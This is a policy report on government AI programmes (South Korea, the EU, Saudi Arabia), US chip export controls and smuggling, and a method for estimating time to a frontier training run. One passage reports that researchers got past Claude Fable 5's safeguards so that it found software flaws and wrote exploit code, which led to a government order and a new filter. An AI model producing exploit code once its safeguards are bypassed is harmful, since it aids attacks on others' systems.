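Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, and in March 2024 released a model that came close to GPT-4 on the company's own tests. But its chatbot, Pi, had no obvious way to earn enough to pay for the next model. Within two weeks of the release, Microsoft had hired the chief executive and most of the staff, and Inflection gave up competing at the frontier.

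A firm can do without a profitable product if its owner is willing to wait for returns. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that had already bought thousands of AI chips for trading, and it still earns little from its models. An analyst should therefore ask who is paying for the next model and what would make them stop.

### What public programmes have produced

CNAS includes a project in its sovereign AI index if a government backs it, ties it to national strategic interests and puts material public money into domestic compute, models or data. The index lists 184 projects in 67 countries, of which 59 per cent are for infrastructure, 32 per cent for models and 9 per cent for data. By June 2026, teams had trained or were training 21 government-backed models from scratch, all far behind the frontier. About two-thirds had fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for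 Kimi K3.

Ten countries account for about 90 per cent of the money governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. But these totals combine plans, signed contracts and money already spent, because the source documents rarely separate them.

Some budgets also cover much more than chips. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a data centre for 4,000 GB200s would cost about $0.3 billion. Most of the budget presumably pays for other things, such as software and services for government departments. An analyst who converted the whole budget into chips would estimate about eleven times as many chips as Abu Dhabi has.

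American companies are involved in most of these projects. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model started from Meta's Llama. CNAS points out that a government that builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies usually still depends on American chips. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent during 2026, but some of those may have an unannounced partner.

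Few governments have programmes that complement one another. Forty per cent of the countries in the index back a single project, and only a handful of places, including India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes in compute, models and data.

### South Korea's contest and Europe's gigafactories

In June 2025, South Korea's science ministry launched a competition to build national models with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The ministry planned to drop one every six months, The Asia Business Daily reported. All five presented their first models on 30 December. The government had committed about 200 billion won ($136 million), according to The Korea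 Times (2025). MiniMax alone spent about that much on R&D compute in a year.

The ministry cut two teams in January, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), and brought in a start-up, Motif Technologies. By August it had a second round of models to evaluate, and it cut Motif. It promised each remaining team about 1,000 GPUs for the rest of the year. Renting them for six months costs 40 billion won a team, or about $27 million, according to Ahn's *GPU support for three national AI teams* (2026), a Korean news report. If they are Nvidia B200s, the type SK Telecom used for A.X K2, each team has about 1 per cent of the chips needed for a run the size of Grok 4's.

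On the day it announced the August results, the ministry was considering a major restructuring because Korean models were so far behind the frontier, according to Money Today (2026). By late September it was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation and considering a separate frontier project. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants to hold the evaluation and start the project. The ministry has recognised the gap, which Saddam's officials would not have reported, but the teams now can't plan much beyond the next few months.

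In February 2025, four months before the Korean competition, the European Commission announced its AI gigafactories, planned data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Chatham House put the EU's planned €20 billion of spending on computing at about 5 per cent of the $500 billion announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. In November 2025 the French president was still calling for the EU to make sovereignty a criterion for selecting the gigafactories, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. In November 2026 Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* that the Commission's president was still describing the gigafactories as a plan, now for seven sites and about €30 billion.

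One finished gigafactory could do far more than all the Korean teams. If its 100,000 chips were GB200s, they would equal 250,000 H100e, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in under three months. The budget looks too small for that. Splitting €30 billion over seven sites gives each about €4.3 billion, which would pay for perhaps 60,000 GB200s at Epoch AI's construction cost.

Europe's larger difficulty is that start-ups and industry would share a gigafactory's chips, whereas each Korean team gets its chips to train one model by a set date. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) rates the EU as a leader in every layer of AI except computing hardware, but it does so by adding up the strengths of the member states. No EU official can order a French developer and a Spanish supercomputing centre to work on the same training run.

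### Building or adopting

Not every government is trying to reach the frontier, so an analyst should check what a programme is meant to produce before judging it. CSET proposes assessing sovereign AI by first identifying the motive, which may be national interest, control over technology, or soft power. The analyst then works out, for hardware, models, data and applications in turn, what the country makes at home and what it gets from abroad. The framework also covers talent, capital, research, governance and security, which CSET thinks policy discussions often neglect.

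CSET sorts five countries by motive. The United States and China fall under national interest, France under technological sovereignty, Singapore under soft power, and India under all three. Singapore's SEA-LION models are meant to represent South-East Asian languages, which they can do without matching Claude. CSET's main conclusion is that countries have "partial sovereignty", meaning they control some layers and are dependent in others.

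This helps work out the target but doesn't give a date. The framework has no thresholds, so a country counts as making models at home whether it trains a small model or a large one.

CSET thinks countries behind the frontier can benefit more from adopting AI quickly than from building their own. Tanner and colleagues agree that no country can realistically make everything itself, and warn that domestic systems may perform worse and leave governments with investments that nobody uses. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on, spreads its purchases across suppliers and requires systems that it can move from one supplier to another. The Brookings Institution published their report and receives funding from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would all benefit from more adoption. Brookings says donations don't influence its findings.

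The case for building is strongest where a modest model is enough and the data can't leave the country. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS, though Apertus is well below the frontier overall. A government might also reasonably adopt foreign models for most uses and pay for a small training programme to keep a team in practice, as long as it doesn't mistake that programme for a frontier project.

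### Which signs predicted results

In August 2025 the Korean ministry had to predict which teams would do best, and it turned down Motif in that first selection. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. Motif has a small research staff, while LG and SK Telecom belong to two of the country's largest business groups. Neither the size of the sponsor nor the selection panel's judgement was a good guide to how well the teams would do.

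The ministry eliminated Motif anyway, because benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Another Korean news report, *Ministry discloses detailed scores* (Choi, Ahn and Seo, 2026), gives the breakdown.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
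| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The experts gave their highest score to LG, which had the lowest benchmark score. Motif may have built a model that does better on tests than in use, although Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The ministry's weighting suited its goal of finding models that Korean businesses and public bodies would use, but an analyst estimating who in South Korea could build a frontier model should keep Motif on the list.

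The number of projects was no guide either. India has 11, more than any other country, but its models are also far behind the frontier. Political enthusiasm is also weak evidence. Hymans notes that France's nuclear programme did well with lukewarm political support, while Europe's leaders have promoted the gigafactories for nearly two years.

The better signs were a named team, chips assigned to it and a date by which it had to show a model. South Korea had all three and produced five models within about five months of choosing its teams. The Abu Dhabi university behind K2-Horizon also had a single team responsible for the whole job. These signs predicted that a model would appear, but none of the models was at the frontier. With about 1 per cent of the necessary chips, even a perfectly run Korean team could not have reached it, so South Korea is more likely to be limited by compute than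 by management.

In the EU, management may be the main constraint. The best evidence of how long such an actor will take is its own record, especially how long it took to get the first chips running in earlier data centres after announcing them. An analyst can measure that delay from public documents and add it to the estimate. This is safer than scoring the quality of a government, and Hymans admits that even the index used in the book is crude.

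## Work out how export controls change the answer

South Korea's teams are short of chips mainly because their government has paid for so few. A Chinese company with plenty of money may not be able to get the chips it wants at any price, because American law requires the seller to obtain a licence. Such an export control restricts the company's access to chips but doesn't change its money, staff or management. Washington can also change the control within days, so anyone estimating what a Chinese firm could build has to state which rules they assume and as of what date.

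The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces these rules. It claims jurisdiction over chips that anyone makes with American technology, including those the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia, and over every later resale. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the real contest is over the computing power for advanced AI and that semiconductors are only the means.

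### What Washington restricts

Sellers need a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to China, or to a Chinese company's data centre in another country. BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 15,832.

China could make its own chips instead, so the United States and its allies also restrict the machines and parts needed to make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it, and BIS has restricted sales to China since December 2024.

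A Chinese company could also design a chip and pay a foreign factory, called a foundry, to make it. BIS tells foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they know and trust the designer or can show otherwise.

Chinese companies used to be able to legally rent chips that were illegal to ship to them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026. The Commerce Department had first restricted access to finished models in June 2026.

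Limits on chip sales and rentals affect how much compute a Chinese firm has this year, while limits on chipmaking tools, memory and foundries affect how many chips China can make several years from now. Limits on access to models hurt their users at once, but they delay a developer only if it copies from those models or uses them in its research.

### How the rules have changed

| Date | What changed | Which gate moved, and for whom |
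|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS required licences for fast AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Chips, for firms in China, though Nvidia soon sold versions that escaped the rule |
| October 2023 | BIS covered those versions, and Chinese firms' sites abroad | Chips, for Chinese firms everywhere |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extended chip licensing to the whole world | Chips, for most states, but only on paper |
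| May 2025 | BIS said it would not enforce that rule | Chips, back to the earlier position |
| January 2026 | BIS began to review sales of H200s to China case by case | Chips, looser for firms in China |
| May 2026 | BIS confirmed that the 2023 rule still covered Chinese firms abroad | Chips, for Chinese subsidiaries, with no new restriction |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models | Access to models, for all users, for 19 days |
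| November 2026 | BIS restricted large rentals to Chinese firms and sales to five more countries | Rented compute, for Chinese firms; chips, for buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |

According to a later Federal Register notice, the 2022 rule covered both chips and the equipment to make them. At first it restricted only chips that were fast and also exchanged data quickly with one another. Nvidia therefore slowed the links between chips and sold the modified version in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In their first year, the controls made Chinese developers' large clusters somewhat less efficient but barely reduced their raw speed.

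The AI Diffusion Rule was the only export control that would have made most states seek permission to import advanced chips in large numbers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says that BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while allowing sales to buyers who accepted security conditions. Most countries could have imported about 790 million TPP up to 2027 without special authorisation. This is roughly 50,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what a training run the size of Grok 4's would need over 90 days. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) says that the rule also controlled the weights of closed models. BIS dropped the rule shortly before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, so it probably delayed few projects.

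In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened export controls by letting Chinese customers apply for chips of the H200's class. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers. Sellers must also show that these sales will not disrupt American orders, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users. As American companies move to newer chips, fewer of them will buy H200s, and the cap will stop rising.

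The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 restriction on Chinese firms abroad into a new section. After BIS abandoned the rule, sellers asked whether it had also stopped enforcing the restriction. In May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the restriction was still in force. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had, so the guidance affected new orders more than existing compute.

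The November 2026 rule was a much bigger change. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100e, which could do 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at the speed SK Telecom achieved. That is somewhat less than training A.X K1 took and about 1/280 of what Grok 4 took.

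A Chinese developer could try to rent 760 H100e at each of several hundred sites. BIS counts sites as one if a network lets them share work, so the developer would have to run them as separate small clusters. It could use these for reinforcement learning, but they would be nearly useless for a large pre-training run. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, which could make enforcement harder because chips used to recommend videos can usually train a language model too.

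Data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. In the five new countries, local companies need a licence to buy advanced chips, but American companies building there don't, provided the exporter reports the sale. Singapore's own model projects therefore need US approval for any new advanced chips they install at home. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a designer's chip isn't restricted.

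The rule may not last in its present form. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals contestable. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so an estimate made in December 2026 should probably include a version in which the rental route reopens.

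### The order that withdrew two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners working on computer security. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an American official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

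Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order setting up government vetting of advanced models before release, but participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June letter the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

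The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic is defending its own product, and the government has published little of its reasoning. But if Anthropic's account is right, the order denied foreigners very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

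Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99 per cent of cases. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, based the decision on a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had to promise to cooperate on future models and that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

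Some European lawmakers called the American power to switch off access a "kill switch". European companies that used Fable 5 lost only part of their access, because Anthropic's older models stayed available. The order shows that American developers need Washington's permission too. A laboratory whose foreign researchers can't use its newest model loses some of the help that AI agents give to research.

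In November BIS formally abolished the Diffusion Rule's control on closed model weights. That probably doesn't prevent another order like the one in June, which came as a letter to one company and did not rely on a published rule.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Export controls reduce an actor's compute only as far as officials can enforce them. In *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.0 million H100 equivalents if all the chips were H100s and 1.8 million if all were GB200s, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 for the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis made its estimate a year later, so both could be right if smuggling continued through 2026.

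Part of the evidence comes from customs records, in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of this gap has an ordinary explanation. Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country that made them. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The customs category also includes servers that aren't restricted.

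Nanos and colleagues infer from the price that many of the servers contain AI chips. Servers that reach China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the price jumped in 2026. They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in the public figures for that year. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight AI chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. The true number could be lower, because the average includes some ordinary servers, or higher, because they think re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips.

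Enforcement has been uneven. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on its trade blacklist.

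Renting was easier than smuggling because it was legal. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh thinks the American government deliberately allowed much of this renting. Officials began to examine it more closely after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that an American agency was mapping how Chinese firms rented chips abroad.

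The November rule had effects before any licence deadline. According to a Korean report that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and banks put loans on hold. Data centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. For now, access to chips seems more restricted than the rule requires, for Malaysian and Thai companies as well as Chinese ones.

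Two legal routes remain under the export controls. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, since the chips never leave the country. Companies outside China can also run Chinese open-weight models for their own customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models to spread in this way.

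### What China can make for itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR went on sale in 2026. By Huawei's own figures, it performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take over 400,000 950PRs.

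This gap between individual chips overstates China's disadvantage, because a country can use more of the weaker ones. That takes more electricity, and Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China ahead of the G7 and its partners in energy. What matters more is how many chips China can make, which depends on two industries at once. The number of finished AI processors is

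N = min(W × d × y, M / m)

where W is the number of silicon wafers that the foundries process, d is the number of chips that fit on each wafer and y is the share that work. M is the supply of high-bandwidth memory stacks and m is the number of stacks each processor needs.

SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, makes chips for Huawei. Without ASML's best machines, it has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which lowers both W and y because it takes more machine time and causes more faults. Memory is a separate limit, because foreign suppliers can no longer legally sell China their best memory. Huawei announced in 2025 that the 950PR would use memory of its own design. If SMIC could make a million working processors a year but China had memory for only 600,000, a better yield at SMIC would not increase the number that could be fitted with memory.

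Estimates of Chinese chip production differ so much that it is safer to use a range than a single forecast. Rhodium Group, for example, tests each American policy against both a strong and a weak increase in production.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad. In its first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big US cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and then narrows. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. This doubles the 2027 gap from 6:1 to 12:1.

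By 2030 the result depends heavily on Chinese chip production. I calculated the lag column with the simple lag formula, assuming the leader's compute grows fivefold a year.

| Policy | Chinese chip production | US-China compute gap in 2030 | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional deal | Weak | 5 to 1 | 12 months |
| Transactional deal | Strong | 3 to 1 | 8 months |
| Strict enforcement | Weak | 17 to 1 | 21 months |
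| Strict enforcement | Strong | 5 to 1 | 12 months |

By this formula, doubling the gap in 2027 adds about five months to China's lag. If the leader's compute grew only threefold a year, the lags in the table would range from 12 to 31 months, and better algorithms would shorten all of them. Even with a twelvefold gap, China would have enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's if its government concentrated them in one developer. Strict enforcement would therefore delay Chinese developers but probably not stop them.

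Export controls would also set a country back in ways the lag doesn't measure. With a twelfth of the compute, it can serve fewer users and run fewer AI agents in research, which could matter more as those agents improve.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House to keep the United States from committing to either. It also says that for either policy, Washington would first need to close the smuggling and unregulated rental routes. A transactional deal gives the United States little leverage if Chinese firms can get the same chips through a reseller.

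### Whether controls preserve the lead

CNAS (2025) argues that compute remains fundamental despite efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1. The country with more of it can train bigger models, serve more people and run the experiments that lead to better methods. CNAS therefore expects the gap in capability to widen as the controls take effect.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would get 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its newest chip, the American advantage would fall to less than fourfold. If other American companies sold comparable chips too, China could come out slightly ahead. The 31-fold figure is higher than any of Rhodium's partly because it assumes no smuggling and counts only one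 year's new chips. It is better read as the most a perfect ban could achieve.

Recent reports fit this argument. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship models, like Z.ai's, are now stalling. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers are losing several methods they had long relied on. But the limits on copying probably explain part of the slowdown.

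The record before November is less favourable to the controls. After four years of them, Chinese models trailed the frontier by only about seven months on average. Goujon and colleagues rate the G7 and its partners dominant in chips and cloud computing but on a par with China in AI models. Supporters of the controls can reply that rented, smuggled and legally bought chips, along with distillation, helped Chinese developers keep up. On that view, the controls have hardly been tested, and 2027 will be the first good test.

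Critics argue that controls make rivals more efficient and more independent. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 without the newest American chips. But DeepSeek's progress is weaker evidence than it looks, because the H800 chips it used were fast, and American firms can use more efficient methods too. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues more broadly that wide restrictions may speed up Chinese self-reliance and hurt American firms without measurably improving security. China could also retaliate by restricting critical raw materials, where Goujon and colleagues rate it dominant.

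According to Rhodium, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But Rhodium also says the Chinese government tries to do without American chips even when it could buy them, and expects this to continue, which weakens Huang's argument. If Rhodium is right, controls speed up a policy that China would follow anyway, though nobody has measured by how much.

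Rhodium's figures allow a rough check of the critics' argument. Suppose strict enforcement makes Chinese chip production strong, while a deal would have kept it weak. The gap in 2030 is then five to one under either policy. Strict enforcement would leave the United States worse off by then only if it raised Chinese output beyond Rhodium's optimistic case. The critics could still be right about the 2030s, which the scenarios don't cover, or about the revenue American companies would lose in the meantime.

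The dispute over export controls depends a lot on when AI will matter most. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who thinks the restrictions will lead China to win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term". Anthropic, in Rhodium's account, expects AI systems that build their successors within months, which would make even a short lead valuable. Nvidia's Jensen Huang sees such systems as a normal step in the technology's development. Anthropic and Nvidia both have a commercial interest in their positions.

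ICLE notes that some sceptics of chip controls want tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies could then buy American chips but would find it harder to replace them with their own. This resembles Rhodium's transactional deal with weak Chinese production, which would give a gap of about five to one in 2030. Strict enforcement could produce the same gap if Chinese production were strong, but under the transactional deal Chinese developers would need American permission for many of their chips.

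## Combine the gates into a time estimate

A chip order that arrives a year late might not delay a country's first frontier model if the country also needs two years to assemble a team. An analyst therefore has to consider all the gates together to know whether any one of them matters. The obvious way is to score each gate and add up the scores.

An analyst can compare chips, capital, talent, data and institutions by estimating how many months an actor would need to obtain each one. Scores out of ten don't allow this, because a four for chips and a four for talent don't mean the same thing, and neither converts into a date. Adding the scores can also rank actors wrongly. A rich state with no chips and an eight for everything else gets 32, and a company with a six for everything gets 30, so the state comes out ahead although it can't train anything. Multiplying the scores would give the state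 zero, and comparing each actor's lowest score would be better still, but neither method produces a time estimate.

### From scores to months

Engineers plan large projects this way, and *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) applies their method to the bomb. The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence, and its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish. Any other task has some slack, which is how late it can run without delaying the project. In the paper's model, every route to the bomb needs one particular component, which can arrive 24 weeks late without holding up the weapon. An embargo that delayed it by 30 weeks would delay the weapon by only six. Removing the biggest obstacle also saves only a limited amount of time. A programme that got all its uranium ready-made would still need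 208 weeks, compared with 338 if it had to make its own.

The formula below is this report's adaptation of such time-based nuclear measures. It is much cruder, using seven tasks while Harney and colleagues use about 200.

Latency = max(C, S, T, D) + E + F + P

C is the time needed to obtain the chips, S to build and power a site, T to assemble a team and D to prepare the data. These steps can run at the same time, so only the longest adds to the total. E is the time for experiments, F for the final training run and P for post-training, which happen one after another.

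Money and institutions have no term of their own because they affect all the others. Harney and colleagues assume that extra resources shorten a task only down to some minimum. That holds here too, since no budget makes a 90-day run finish in a week on the same chips. Bad management lengthens the tasks. If an actor can't get an input at any price, the time for the task that needs it is infinite, and so is the total.

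### Putting a range on each task

Epoch AI gives rough lead times for getting computing power. An actor can rent up to about $30 million worth of computing power almost at once, and can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. Building a new data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips takes one to two years, and building a very large one, or its power plant, takes two to three. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

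Location also affects how long a project takes. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major operator needs 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude the search for land and early planning, and individual projects vary enormously. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, while Colt needed six years after buying the land to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai.

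A sensible range runs from the fastest time a comparable actor has managed to the slowest time that would not be surprising. The record time is usually a bad choice for the fast end. For example, xAI built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days, but it started with an empty factory and an owner willing to spend billions at once.

Putting the average of each range into the formula underestimates the total time when tasks run in parallel. Suppose the site and the team are each equally likely, independently, to take 12 or 24 months. Each averages 18 months, but both are ready at 12 months only one time in four, so the average wait for the pair is 21 months. The more tasks run in parallel, the more likely it is that at least one is late. A spreadsheet can account for this by drawing a random length for every task and repeating the calculation a few thousand times.

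The binding gate is the parallel task that most often takes longest. The analyst then looks for a substitute, recalculates, and notes which supplier could stop each version of the plan. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) shows why checking suppliers matters. It sketches a frontier project for a coalition such as the EU, Canada and Australia, with a budget of about $500 billion over four years and some 3 million chips. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch, though a typical German data centre takes longer than that to open.

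The plan gets around the problem by spending about $25 billion to rent chips and take over public supercomputers while the coalition builds its own sites. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for its Memphis capacity, $25 billion would rent a cluster of roughly 300,000 H100e for 20 months. Two years therefore seems possible, but only if the cloud companies agree to rent, and most of the large ones are American. Leicht expects Washington to consider blocking chip sales too, and proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold European chipmaking machines in return. The project would also need foreign AI agents at first, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

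### A rich state with few chips

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund manages more than $900 billion, although it has put much of that into Saudi companies and projects. It owns Humain, the kingdom's AI company, jointly with the state oil company Aramco, which holds 49 per cent. The question here is how soon Humain could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's if Saudi Arabia made this a national priority in December 2026 and American chip sales continued. A run that size takes the equivalent of 214,000 H100 chips for 90 days and about 180 megawatts of power.

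Humain has nothing like this yet. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that in October the company announced a plan with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 GPUs, arriving from late 2026 into 2027. Of those megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The other 34 megawatts would hold about 11,000 GPUs, equal to some 27,000 H100e if they are as fast as GB200s. That is an eighth of what the run needs. The chips due in 2027 are newer and faster, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

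Humain is borrowing for grid connections well before it has the chips to use them. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans Humain signed in November. One provides up to $293 million for GPUs that would use about 25 megawatts, and the other up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt, 40 times as much. According to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh was out to tender in October, with an option to double it. The site would be just big enough if Humain doubled it.

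| Task | Months | Reason for the range | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6–18 | Half a year for a large order, more for a licence on this scale | The US government, Nvidia |
| Site and power | 18–34 | 22 months in the neighbouring UAE; less because a tender is under way, or up to a year more if war in the region drags on | Builders and equipment suppliers |
| Team | 12–24 | Humain has worked on Arabic models far below the frontier | No single supplier |
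| Data | 6–12 | Free web text, but a new team must build or buy its post-training tasks | No single supplier |
| Experiments | 6–12 | Meta needed nine months to rebuild its pre-training methods | As for chips |
| Final run | 3–4 | 90 days, plus time for faults | As for chips |
| Post-training | 1–3 | A few weeks of running time, plus preparation | As for chips |

Of the tasks that run in parallel, the site takes longest in both the best and worst cases. Adding the later tasks gives 18 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 28 months at best and 34 + 12 + 4 + 3 = 53 at worst. All the tasks are very unlikely to take their longest times together. If each task is equally likely to take any time within its range, and the tasks don't affect one another, about four outcomes in five fall between 34 and 47 months, or late 2029 to late 2030.

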